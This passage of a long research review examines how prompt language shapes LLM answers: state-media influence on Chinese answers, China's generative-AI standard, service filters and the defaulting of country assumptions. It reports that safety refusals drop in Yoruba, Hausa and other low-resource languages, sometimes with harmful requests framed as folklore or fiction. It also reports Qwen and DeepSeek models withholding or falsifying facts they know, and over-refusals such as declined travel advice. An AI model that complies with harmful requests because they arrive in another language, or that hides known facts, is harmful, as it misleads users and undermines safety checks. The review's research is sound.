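Waight and colleagues also found that the matching pages outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This comparison is a little unfair because it counts copied passages on one side but only Wikipedia's own pages on the other. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

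### What commercial models have memorised

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models instead. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether each model produced something very close to the last ten.

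The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The formulaic style of official language does not seem to explain this, because the state phrases should have been harder to guess. When the researchers looked up how each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX, about 44 percent of the ordinary openings had only one ending, compared with 6 percent of the state ones.

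The researchers repeated the test on ten newer models and published the results on their website. The page, *Memorization Evidence*, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Part of the increase may come from the method. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much, which gave them more chances to produce a matching passage. Comparing state and ordinary phrases within each model is more reliable, and the state phrases still have higher rates.

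Memorised phrases are good evidence that a model was trained on state-coordinated text, but weak evidence that the text changed its answers. A model can reproduce a slogan and still give answers critical of the government that wrote it.

### Adding scripted news to a model

To find out whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues ran their further pretraining experiment on Llama 2, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. Separate copies learned from one of three kinds of Chinese text:

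- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages of similar length that did not closely match any state-coordinated text

Every copy then received the same post-training, almost all of it in English. The researchers asked each copy 144 Chinese-language questions about China. The judge model, GPT-4o, compared the answers with those of a copy that had received the post-training but no extra Chinese text.

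After 6,400 scripted articles, the judge rated the new answer as more favourable to China almost 80 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the articles had made no difference. This figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers became, but some of the changes were large. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original copy answered that it was. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". The copy trained on other state-controlled news also answered that China was not an autocracy, but described its system as a hybrid. The copy trained on web pages still described it as autocratic.

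All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to China, and scripted news had the strongest effect. The effect was weaker in English, and answers about other countries changed much less. Repeating the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1, led to the same conclusions.

The scripted articles were in Simplified Chinese. Their spillover was largest in Traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, which fits the number of tokens each language shares with Simplified Chinese. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, so some of what a model learns about a character from Chinese text can affect its Japanese. Vietnamese has borrowed many Chinese words but writes them in the Latin alphabet, and scripted news affected it less. A Japanese user could therefore get an answer shaped by a government that has no control over the Japanese press.

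### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to its English version. The researchers had translated the answers into the same language, and the assistants did not know which was which. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

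Language did affect answers about other countries, but in both directions, so the effects roughly cancelled out in that second average. The article's supplement shows that these questions fell into two groups, with most assistants choosing the Chinese-prompted answer in one and the English-prompted answer in the other.

In a larger test that used judge models, several of the tested models gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain and the United States. On China, the gap was bigger for the larger model from each company. The judge preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt 68.8 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The figures were 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o.

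The questions researchers write, such as whether a leader is a dictator, may differ from those users ask. Waight and colleagues therefore collected 952 real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from a public set of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. However, the researchers estimated that only about 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in the ChatGPT set were about Chinese politics. Nearly half of the political conversations they read were requests to write something, such as a school essay, rather than questions.

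The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. *Model Audit* repeated the comparison on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The gap was in the same direction for all nine. Even for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose English answers were already favourable, the judges preferred the Chinese-prompted answer about China 59 percent of the time.

### Thirty-seven countries

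China could be a special case, so the last of the six studies looked at 37 other countries. Each is home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language, so its own media probably supplied much of the training text in that language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. They then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

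The less free a country's press, the stronger the models' tendency to answer more favourably in its national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, the two Claude models showed little difference between the languages, and the GPT models were, if anything, a little less favourable in the national language.

The pattern remained when Waight and colleagues used Spanish or Chinese in place of English, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. This suggests that it doesn't come from something particular to English, such as English-language writers being especially critical of unfree countries. They also asked the models about the United States and China in all 37 languages. The models generally weren't more favourable to the United States in languages they handled badly, as they should have been if they simply wrote blander and more positive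 answers in those languages. Answers in the languages of the less free countries did, however, show some extra favour towards China.

The result is still a correlation across a modest number of countries. Only ten of the 37, including India, Vietnam, Turkey and Turkmenistan, fall into the two least free groups. These countries differ from Norway in many ways besides press freedom, including wealth and how much of their public life takes place online.

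*Cross-National Audit*, another page on the team's website, reports the same pattern for newer models. Its scoring is less uniform than the original's, because a panel of six judge models scored most of the new answers but a single model scored those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. As in *Model Audit*, the team left out questions a model refused to answer. This removed 2.5 percent of the questions for GPT-5.5 but 33.6 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so their results are based on different sets of questions.

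Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most if it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrasing, and writes in a language that has little other text online and few speakers abroad. This can happen without propaganda. In a smaller study of countries' vaccine schedules, they found signs that public health authorities influence models in the same way. The audit covered only official national languages, so it left out Uyghur, which is probably among the most exposed because so much of its web text comes from state media.

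### Two scripts for one language

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) compares models' answers to prompts in Simplified and Traditional Chinese. The internet is less censored in Taiwan and Hong Kong, where people write Traditional characters, than on the mainland, where they write Simplified. Because the same sentence can be written word for word in both scripts, a difference between the answers can't come from grammar, politeness or a translator's choice of words, as it can between Chinese and English. Leaving English out also avoids the effect of its having far more training text than any other language.

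The researchers tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta between November 2024 and January 2025. They ran each prompt, "Tell me about" followed by a subject, ten times. The 1,147 sensitive subjects included the names of political prisoners and keywords that Chinese platforms censor. The researchers used 491 neutral nouns as controls.

ChatGPT's answers sometimes differed sharply between Simplified and Traditional Chinese characters. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, it described their language, farming and festivals and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with the Han majority. In Traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide.

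To see how general this was, Ahmed and colleagues used four measures. They counted refusals and scored how opinionated the answers were. They also trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, from Chinese Wikipedia, and used it to look for answers that resembled censored text. The fourth measure was how closely the answers associated each subject with positive or negative adjectives. They applied each measure to seven models, once with Chinese prompts and once with English prompts that asked for an answer in one of the scripts, which gives 14 tests per measure. The table, compiled from their published results, gives the number of tests with a statistically significant difference.

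| What the test looked for | Sensitive subjects | Neutral nouns |
|---|---|---|
| More refusals in either script | 12 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Less opinionated answers in Simplified | 10 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| More answers resembling censored text in Simplified | 7 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Weaker links to opinionated adjectives in Simplified | 3 of 14 | 6 of 14 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven models show "censorship bias", partly because significant differences were more common on the sensitive subjects (32 compared with 21). Most of that gap comes from refusals, where they counted a difference in either direction as evidence. With Chinese prompts, the models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850), which is hard to explain by censored text. One model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, accounts for most of this difference between the scripts.

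Excluding refusals, the totals are 20 of 42 for the sensitive subjects and 18 of 42 for the nouns. There were more than twice as many sensitive subjects as nouns, which makes a small difference easier to detect among them. Only the measure of opinion shows a clear contrast in the expected direction. On the classifier, the two Claude models reversed the pattern when prompted in Chinese, with almost no censored-looking answers in Simplified and a substantial share in Traditional. A stronger analysis would calculate the difference-in-differences for each model.

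The design also leaves one large factor uncontrolled, because different populations use the two scripts. People in Taiwan would probably write about Beijing differently from people in Shanghai even if neither government censored anything. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the amount of training text differs between the scripts and that emigrants around the world use both. A model might also treat the script as a clue to where the user lives.

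Waight and colleagues found that scripted news in Simplified characters also strongly affected answers in Traditional characters. If that happens in commercial models, part of the influence is common to both writing systems, so the gap between answers in the two is smaller than the full influence.

### Ordinary opinion, translation or post-training

Part of the effect in the Llama 2 experiment could come from the patriotism of people who write in Chinese, since ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable. But patriotism doesn't easily explain why scripted articles had a stronger effect than other news on similar topics. It also fits the results from the 37 countries poorly. Norwegians are presumably as patriotic as Turkmens, yet answers in a country's own language tended to favour its government only in less free countries.

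Opinion cannot be completely separated from government control, because the ordinary web pages came largely from a censored internet. Removing every page that matched a government script does not restore criticism that censors deleted or that people decided not to post, so comparing scripted news with web pages may understate the government's total influence. Comparing scripted news with other state-controlled news has the same weakness, because the government restricts those articles too.

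Translation is a less convincing explanation. If the Chinese word for "dictator" were milder than the English one, answers about British and American leaders should also have become more favourable in Chinese, but there was no clear sign of this. Clumsy Chinese can't explain the results for the real users' questions either, because Chinese speakers wrote those questions and the researchers translated them into English. The judge models were given each pair of answers once in each language. In the 37-country audit, the judging language made almost no difference for the GPT models, but the results for the Claude models were somewhat weaker when the answers were judged in the national language. Translation may therefore have exaggerated some of the gaps, but it is unlikely to have created the whole pattern.

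Post-training is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out for commercial models. It can't explain the differences between the copies of Llama 2, which all received the same post-training. But companies do far more post-training, much of it in English. This might have taught a model to discuss China critically in English while leaving its Chinese answers closer to the training text, or it might have added a slant of its own. When Waight and colleagues translated their post-training examples into Chinese, all three kinds of added text had a smaller effect. The gap between a commercial model's English and Chinese answers may therefore depend as much on how thoroughly the company post-trained it in Chinese as on how much state media its training text contained.

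### From Llama 2 to commercial models

The experiment shows that adding government-scripted news to a model's training text can make its answers more favourable to that government. The copies of the model differed only in the added text, so that text must be the cause. This is much stronger evidence than a difference between a finished product's answers in two languages.

The experiment does not show how much of the gap in ChatGPT or Claude has the same cause. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese, and all the text added to one of the copies was scripted, whereas only 1.64 percent of the Chinese pages in CulturaX matched state-coordinated media. The scripted articles also came near the end of training, and the researchers warn in their summary for Good Authority that recently added documents tend to influence a model more. All three differences probably make the effect larger than it would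 be in a commercial model. On the other hand, a commercial model may see the same official phrases thousands of times.

Measuring the effect properly would require training a large model twice, with and without state media, which Waight and colleagues considered too expensive. They therefore base their argument about commercial models on all six studies together. They say that each study has other possible explanations, but that state control of the media best explains the whole set. This is convincing evidence for the direction of the effect, especially since the newer models show it too, but there is still no good estimate of its size.

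The experiment also tested only the effect of adding a government's text to a model, whereas Franco's censors mostly removed text. The nearest test of removal is older and uses simpler technology. Ahmed and colleagues describe how Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, who later worked on the *Nature* article, compared numerical representations of words learned from Baidu Baike with others learned from Chinese Wikipedia. The two sets linked censored concepts to very different adjectives. But the encyclopedias also differ in what their editors add, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removal.

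A language gap is also an unreliable measure of progress. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could close it by internally translating every question into another language. Users would then get the same answer in Chinese and English, but state media would still be in the training text. In the Llama 2 experiment, state media affected the English answers too.

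## Differences added by developers and services

Chinese training text can slant a model even if its developer has no political aim, but developers in China also have a legal duty to control what their models say. They can do this in post-training, with a service filter, or both. The Interim Measures, government rules in force since August 2023, require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid it from producing content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it launches. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

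### What the Chinese standard requires

The Interim Measures are vague about how a company should show that it complies. A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is much more specific. Companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft it, and it took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 kinds of risky content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and breaches of business ethics, and describes three tests of a model's answers.

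| What the test measures | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% |

Providers also need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update weekly. They have to screen what users type and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited content.

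The limit on unnecessary refusals matters because Liu and colleagues expected developers to make their models refuse too broadly without a penalty. The standard requires the set of questions a model should answer to cover China's political system, image and history, among other subjects. A model therefore can't pass by refusing everything about Chinese politics, but its answers must not harm the national image. Repeating the official account satisfies both requirements, which gives developers a reason to train models to reframe.

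The limit may be weak in practice. CEIAS points out that companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so a model could pass while still refusing innocent questions that come close to a sensitive subject. Pan and Xu give a possible example in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*. DeepSeek refused to give them travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, perhaps because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

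The 90 percent pass mark applies to the model's own output, before any other processing. A company therefore can't meet it with a service filter alone and has to put some of the restrictions into the model. If the company publishes the model's parameters, people who download it get those restrictions too.

The standard's only language requirement for the question banks is that they cover "each language supported by the service, such as Chinese and English". It sets no minimum number of questions for each language and no separate pass mark. If a company wrote 1,900 questions in Chinese and 100 in English, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 50 in English. The model could fail all 50, along with 40 of the Chinese questions, and still pass with 91 percent. The section on the keyword library contains nothing about language.

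It is also unclear how strictly anyone applies the standard. A catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), lists it as "recommended", and the testing methods are in an appendix marked "for reference". CEIAS nevertheless describes the 2,000-question test as a condition of approval. CSET, the American research centre that translated the text, doubts in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* that companies rushing to release new models will follow it closely. The standard is therefore weak evidence of what a company did to a particular model, though it is good evidence of what regulators want.

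### Does the developer or the language matter more?

A tester can separate the effects of developer and language by asking Chinese and foreign models the same questions in both Chinese and English. Pan and Xu did this with 145 questions about Chinese politics, mostly on subjects the government is known to have censored. They tested nine models from 2023 and 2025 and asked each question in 100 separate conversations. One Chinese model, Baidu's Ernie Bot, answered only in Chinese.

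With Chinese prompts, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five foreign models refused more than 3 percent of the time. All the models that Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign developers. The developer gap shrank on the 30 least sensitive questions, so a general tendency to refuse does not fully explain it.

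ChatGLM's low rate may be a clue to the cause, because its developer released that version before the Interim Measures took effect. But it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Lim and Röttger combined 60 political issues from American and Chinese news with 100 kinds of writing request, such as a letter to the user's boss or the plot of a novel. With three framings and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts. Two American and two Chinese models responded to all of them, and a judge model rated each text as positive, neutral or negative about the issue. On average, changing the language altered the answers slightly more than changing from an American to a Chinese developer. The differences were 0.066 and 0.056 respectively, on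 a measure where 0 means identical sets of answers.

Language mattered most on the issues related to China. The table gives the share of answers on these issues that were mostly or entirely positive, and the share that were refusals.

| Model | Positive, English | Positive, Chinese | Refused, English | Refused, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (American) | 11.2% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
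| Llama 3.3 (American) | 11.9% | 22.0% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Chinese) | 16.1% | 38.0% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3 (Chinese) | 12.8% | 39.0% | 1.7% | 5.3% |

Switching to Chinese raised the positive share by 10 to 26 points. On average, the Chinese developers' models were more positive than the American ones by only 3 points in English and 12 in Chinese. On issues related to the United States, the developer mattered more than the language. The American models were more positive by 8 points in English and 10 in Chinese, while switching languages changed each model's share by 5 points or less. These issues are an imperfect control, because Lim and Röttger took them from Chinese news and they include the role of giant pandas in diplomacy.

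Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Pan and Xu counted refusals, and foreign models hardly ever refused in either language, so switching languages could do little to change their refusal rates. Lim and Röttger mainly measured what models wrote when they did answer. The few refusals in their data resemble Pan and Xu's result, because switching to Chinese clearly increased refusals only in the two Chinese models.

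The two studies also asked about different subjects. Pan and Xu asked about dissidents and protests, which Chinese censors try to remove from public discussion. Chinese newspapers constantly write favourably about many of Lim and Röttger's issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance or China's push for self-reliance in technology. A plausible explanation for both results is that a developer's rules largely determine whether a model answers, while the training text in each language strongly influences what it then says. Neither study proves this, because Chinese and American developers also train their models on different text.

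### Kimi and GLM in Chinese and English

Some models show a much larger language gap than these averages. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The test measures the share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

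The low scores in Spanish and Arabic suggest that Kimi doesn't default to official phrases in every language other than English. The result doesn't show whether the difference comes from Chinese training text or from rules that Moonshot added, because both would mainly affect the Chinese answers. CAISI also belongs to a government that sees China as a competitor in AI, so independent confirmation would be useful.

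The CEIAS test in April 2026 offers some support, though it used a later Kimi model and a different kind of question. CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries, such as how Australia views the international order or how Estonia treats its political opposition, and a separate set about Taiwan. Claude scored how far each answer replaced the country in question with China or the party's views. On the ten most sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 did this to a significant degree in 41 percent of its English answers and 83 percent of its Mandarin ones. The figures for DeepSeek V3.2 were 35 and 75 percent. Zhipu's GLM-5 had the biggest gap, with 8 percent in English and 62 percent in Mandarin. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored about 14 percent in both.

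Training text probably does not explain the most extreme answers. Chinese articles about Australia may well be slanted, but they would not normally switch halfway through to praising the leadership of the Communist Party. A trained response to sensitive topics, or an instruction that a service adds to the user's question, would explain this better.

Qwen's average is also less reassuring because its party-line answers were concentrated on Taiwan. In English, it gave a party-line answer to the question about a country's Taiwan policy 86 percent of the time, more than any other model. If the ten topics count equally, that question accounts for almost 9 of Qwen's 14 points. When the subject was Taiwan itself, 97.5 percent of Qwen's English answers followed the party line, including one about the national cuisine. The model seems to apply a strict rule on this narrow subject in both languages.

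The test has several weaknesses:

- Each model answered each question only once in each language.
- Claude scored the answers, without a blind panel of human judges.
- A machine translated the questions into Mandarin.
- The models ran through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts. Some hosts may add instructions or use modified versions, and the hosts could have changed in the four weeks between the English and Mandarin tests.
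- There was no American model for comparison, so part of the language gap may not be specific to Chinese developers.

GLM-5's 54-point gap is too large to attribute to ordinary chance, but because the model was accessed through OpenRouter, it is hard to tell whether the model or its host was responsible. The result also may not apply to later versions. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) quotes Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 Flash answering "Yes" when asked in English whether China violates human rights. That answer is consistent with GLM-5's low rate in English, so a tester would still need to ask in Mandarin to see whether the gap remains.

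### Blocking by the service

A filter can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues sent 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services in March 2025. They asked each question five times in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and compared the data that reached their browser with what appeared on the screen.

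When asked who leads China, Qwen's model named Xi Jinping and described his position. The service then replaced this answer with a warning about inappropriate content. A tester who saw only the warning could easily have concluded that the model had refused to answer.

The services blocked questions before the model had written anything, after a web search, or while the answer was appearing. The table shows the share of questions that each service blocked at least once.

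| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The choice of company made far more difference than the language. But a service can block a similar number of questions in two languages and still block different ones. The filters that check users' questions at Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao stopped exactly the same questions in both Chinese scripts, but a largely different set in English. Qwen's filter stopped two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, though both usually got full answers in Chinese. Separate keyword lists for the two languages could produce this pattern. Testers should therefore compare results for each question as well as the totals.

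Repeated runs are also more important for filters that check the model's answer than for those that block a question before the model answers. Four of the five services were completely consistent when they blocked a question beforehand. Filters that check the answer were erratic because the model words it differently each time. Counting each service separately, these filters blocked 349 questions at least once but only 29 of them in all five runs.

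Ablove and colleagues counted only blocking by the service, not refusals by the model, so Doubao's low figures don't mean that it answers freely. In Liu and colleagues' study, Doubao would not even classify most requests about organising people in China.

AIthropology Lab's more recent *The answers that disappear* (2026) tested nine models on feminism in China. On 17 November 2026, the testers asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The model's visible reasoning described the question as sensitive and called for "factual and balanced information". The model found 29 search results, opened five and began to summarise them. Twice during the test, text appeared on the screen and then vanished, as it would if a filter had removed it. A few questions on one night can't show how common this is, but they suggest that testers should record the screen as well as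 save the final answer.

Earlier questions can affect the answers to later ones. When Pan and Xu tested the services by hand, some sensitive prompts ended the whole conversation. Ernie Bot, for example, suggested changing the subject and then erased the chat. A service might also suspend an account after repeated blocked questions, as the Chinese standard requires. If a tester asks the Chinese questions first and then the English ones from the same account, a penalty triggered by the Chinese questions could be mistaken for strictness in English.

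### Knowledge that a model withholds

Running an open-weight model outside the company's service removes the filter, but it doesn't show why a fact is missing from an answer. The model may never have learned the fact, or training may have taught it to leave the fact out. Researchers can find out which by asking the same question many times and comparing the answers with a list of established facts.

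In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models usually gave false or incomplete answers but occasionally gave correct ones, so they must have learned at least some of the facts. When asked to check their own answers, they could also pick out the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model could, so the correct answers were probably not just luck.

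Casademunt and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the models often answered falsely, so their results don't show how often Qwen withholds facts in ordinary use. They do show that gaps in the training text can't be the whole explanation. A tester can apply the same reasoning across languages. If a model regularly states a fact in English and never in Chinese, its parameters contain the fact. It may still recall the fact poorly in Chinese, so the test also needs equally obscure control topics.

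A restriction in one model may not carry over to another model trained on its answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, trained on the first one's answers, said that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". Casademunt and colleagues found that a version of Meta's Llama trained on DeepSeek's answers stated falsehoods much less often than DeepSeek's own model. But NVIDIA also used data from Chinese models, and its model still gave Beijing's position on Taiwan in Simplified Chinese, so the only safe course is to test each derived model separately.

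### Whether less-used languages are looser

Few Soviet clerks were responsible for Estonian books, and a developer may likewise have few people who can check a model in Yoruba or Hausa. Research on AI safety concentrates on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main conferences on language technology. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language, and half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

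The gap that Yong and colleagues describe between research on English and on other languages has widened in number of papers. Papers on English alone rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while those covering any other language rose from 1 to 35. However, the proportion covering other languages grew slightly. There is less evidence about companies. Of 24 leading models with a published technical report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Some companies may have done such work without reporting it.

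Less testing may make a model more permissive, though it doesn't necessarily. The most direct evidence that it does comes from requests for harmful help. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 and found that it refused about 90 percent of such requests in English, but 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 in Igbo, 40 in Hausa and 35 in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

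These figures probably exaggerate the effect of language. Faruna used only 14 requests per language and paired each with an English request that had the same harmful aim. The English requests asked for harmful help directly, while those in the other languages often presented it as folklore, history or fiction, which might have worked in English too. Faruna also identified refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "I can't", so a longer refusal written in Yoruba would have counted as compliance.

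*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) also reports a sharp fall in refusals. Two Llama models and Aya 101 refused many requests in English but none in Yoruba, and GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell by 46 percentage points. But a model that doesn't understand a dangerous request may neither refuse it nor give any useful help, so the study recommends reporting how often a model understood the request alongside how often it refused. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood most requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and rarely gave harmful help in any of them. This makes it harder to attribute its successor's low refusal rates in Faruna's test to language alone.

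*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the activity inside models that accompanies refusals in English. When the same harmful requests were in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili, less than 10 percent of this signal remained for most combinations of model and language. That would explain why a model might refuse less often in these languages, but a weak signal doesn't by itself show that the model gave a harmful answer.

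Models from different developers still behave differently in these languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages on questions written for the region. About half of Qwen's answers were unsafe, while 84 percent of those from xAI's Grok 3 were safe. Claude Sonnet refused 27 percent of the time, so not every model was permissive.

The thin-supervision hypothesis has fairly good support for older and smaller models in some African languages, but weaker support for large models from 2025. Faruna's and the Yoruba results are weak evidence about models released in late 2026. The studies also mostly concern dangerous requests, but the hypothesis predicts looser political restrictions too. Kimi's results fit that prediction, because it repeated fewer party talking points in Spanish and Arabic than in English, one of the two languages the Chinese standard names. But the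 difference was at most 7 points, and ordinary differences in the training text could explain it.

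## Language as a clue to who is asking

Portugal's censors used the language of a book to guess who would read it, assuming that people who read French were educated. A chatbot asked a question in Spanish may similarly guess the user's country. This is often helpful, since someone who asks in Italian which plug fits the sockets probably wants to know about Italy and would find it tiresome to be asked where they are.

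Language is a weaker clue when many countries share it. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, in 12 languages and without naming a country. One answer to the Spanish question about the national emergency number was 911, which is right in Mexico and the United States but not in Spain, where the number is 112. The models generally favoured countries with many speakers. In Spanish, answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina were overrepresented, and answers for Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua were underrepresented. In French, the models favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

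Even a model that always picked the most likely country would often be wrong. Suppose 25 of every 100 people who ask in Spanish live in Mexico, and no other country has more. The Mexican answer is then the best single guess, but it could be wrong for up to 75 of those 100 people.

Models also gave American answers to people who had shown no sign of being American. In the eleven languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50 percent of cases, although it matches the local one only 26 percent of the time. Usually the model added it to a correct local answer, but in 6.5 percent of responses it replaced the local answer. When asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date of the US Constitution. Post-trained models gave American answers more often than their base models. Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that post-training encourages models to list several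 answers, which tend to include the American one.

A model that infers a user's country from their language is especially likely to misjudge people who have moved abroad, because they may ask in one country's language about another country's rules. The mistake can be serious for an exile. If someone who fled Iran asks in Persian how to organise a protest in Berlin, an answer that applies Iranian law could discourage them from holding a legal protest.

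### Sixty questions that name no country

The June 2026 study by Wang and Suresh measured how often models make this guess on legal and administrative matters. It used 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", each in English and Mandarin. Four of the models came from American developers and three from Chinese ones. The study also varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. Each model received every prompt with no added instruction, with an instruction to be direct and concise, and with an instruction to give a single best answer. One bilingual person read all 2,520 answers, without knowing which model had written them, and recorded which country's rules each one used. A second person recoded 150 of them and agreed on 83 percent.

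The table pools the published results for all seven models. "No single country" covers answers that compared several countries, general answers, and a few refusals.

| System prompt | English: American rules | English: no single country | Chinese: China's rules | Chinese: no single country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 72% | 51% | 48% |
| Direct and concise | 25% | 73% | 45% | 53% |
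| One answer only | 75% | 9% | 53% | 43% |

Without an added instruction, about 46 percent of the English answers compared several countries, but only 12 percent of the Chinese ones did. A Chinese speaker in Toronto was therefore much less likely than an English-speaking neighbour to see that the rules vary by country.

Asking for a direct and concise answer made little difference. Demanding a single answer tripled the share of English answers that used American rules, but hardly changed the share of Chinese answers that used China's. In Chinese, the comparisons disappeared and general answers became more common. So a company that tells its chatbot to be decisive may make it guess the user's country more often, at least in English.

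All seven models shifted in the same direction under all three conditions, so the developer's home country doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-5.4 never used American rules when the question was in Chinese, and Qwen3-8B never used Chinese rules when the question was in English. The size of the shift is less certain. With no added instruction, switching to Chinese raised the American models' use of China's rules by 43 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from 17 to 65.

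The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. One Chinese prompt uses *xingzheng fuyi*, the mainland Chinese legal term for an administrative appeal, which itself hints at the country. Real users' sentences often contain other clues. Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location or say which country its answer covers.

A model may infer the user's country but not use it when answering. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, gave models conversations with clues to one of ten countries, such as a thermometer bought from the French shop Fnac, and then asked for a temperature, price or distance. The best models could name the country about 80 percent of the time after one clue and almost always after two. They were much less reliable at answering in that country's units. Stating the country explicitly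 narrowed the gap for most models, and telling the models to work out the user's background before answering largely closed it.

This makes it harder to test whether a model is inferring who the reader is. If adding "I live in Canada" doesn't change the answer, the model's answer may not depend on the user's country, or the model may have registered the country but failed to apply it.

### Restrictions that come with the subject

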